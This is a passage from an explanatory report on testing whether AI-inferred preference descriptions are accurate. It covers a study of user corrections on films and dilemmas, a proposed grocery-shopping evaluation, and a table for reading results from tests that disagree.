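| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Corrections improved predictions in three of the four cases. In the fourth, people clearly preferred the corrected summary of their taste in films, even though the model that produced it predicted no better. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just told the system. The corrections could also have been true but irrelevant to those 20 pairs of films.

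The accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers chose after the study, using other participants' data. With the settings used during the study, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. People gave their ratings under those original settings, so both groups in the film study preferred summaries from a model whose predictions had barely improved. Wojtowicz and colleagues think the original settings gave the corrections too much weight compared with the choices. Corrections helped most when the model was given only a few choices.

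The experiment also included something close to a separating choice. The researchers looked for new pairs on which the corrected and uncorrected models disagreed, and participants rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate in all four cases. But they saw each prediction before rating it, which may have influenced them, whereas Maya would choose before seeing any prediction. The accuracy test also used the other 19 choices from the same session to predict each one, so it can't show whether the corrections would still help a month later.

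A system could filter out careless corrections by testing them on old choices. The household system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* accepts a new rule only if the rule doesn't lower the system's accuracy on earlier decisions. This is sensible if preferences are stable, as the paper assumes. But if Maya wrote "I want to buy fewer ready meals", her edit would fit her old orders poorly, and the system might reject a true statement about what she wants. The grocery study should therefore keep every edit and test it on new choices.

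### Reading the results

The tests will sometimes disagree, and the pattern of disagreement can help to identify what went wrong.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The description predicts later orders but fails the separating choices | The model found something that usually goes along with the real preference, such as low prices when the shopper wants large packs |
| Shoppers accept the description, but it predicts no better than what most shoppers choose | The description is probably true of most people and says little about this one |
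| The description passes the separating choices, but shoppers reject it | It may describe what people choose but not what they want to choose, or they may be unaware of the pattern or unwilling to admit it |
| Shoppers accept the claims and reject the decoys, but the separating choices go the other way | The claims may describe what people say they value, while habit, temptation or another preference determines what they buy |
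| The raw orders predict much better than the description | The description leaves out useful information, though what it includes may be true |
| The claims are mostly right, but the Brier score is poor | The model recovered many of the preferences, but its stated confidence is a poor guide to which ones |
| Corrections make shoppers like the description more but don't improve predictions | The corrections may be irrelevant to the choices tested, or shoppers may like seeing their own words |
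| Every method does badly, and shoppers often change their own choices | The options may be too similar, or there may be no stable preference to recover |
| The description beats the simple methods and passes the separating choices, shoppers accept it but not the decoys, and the results hold a month later | This is strong evidence of recovery for the kind of preference and the situations that the study tested |
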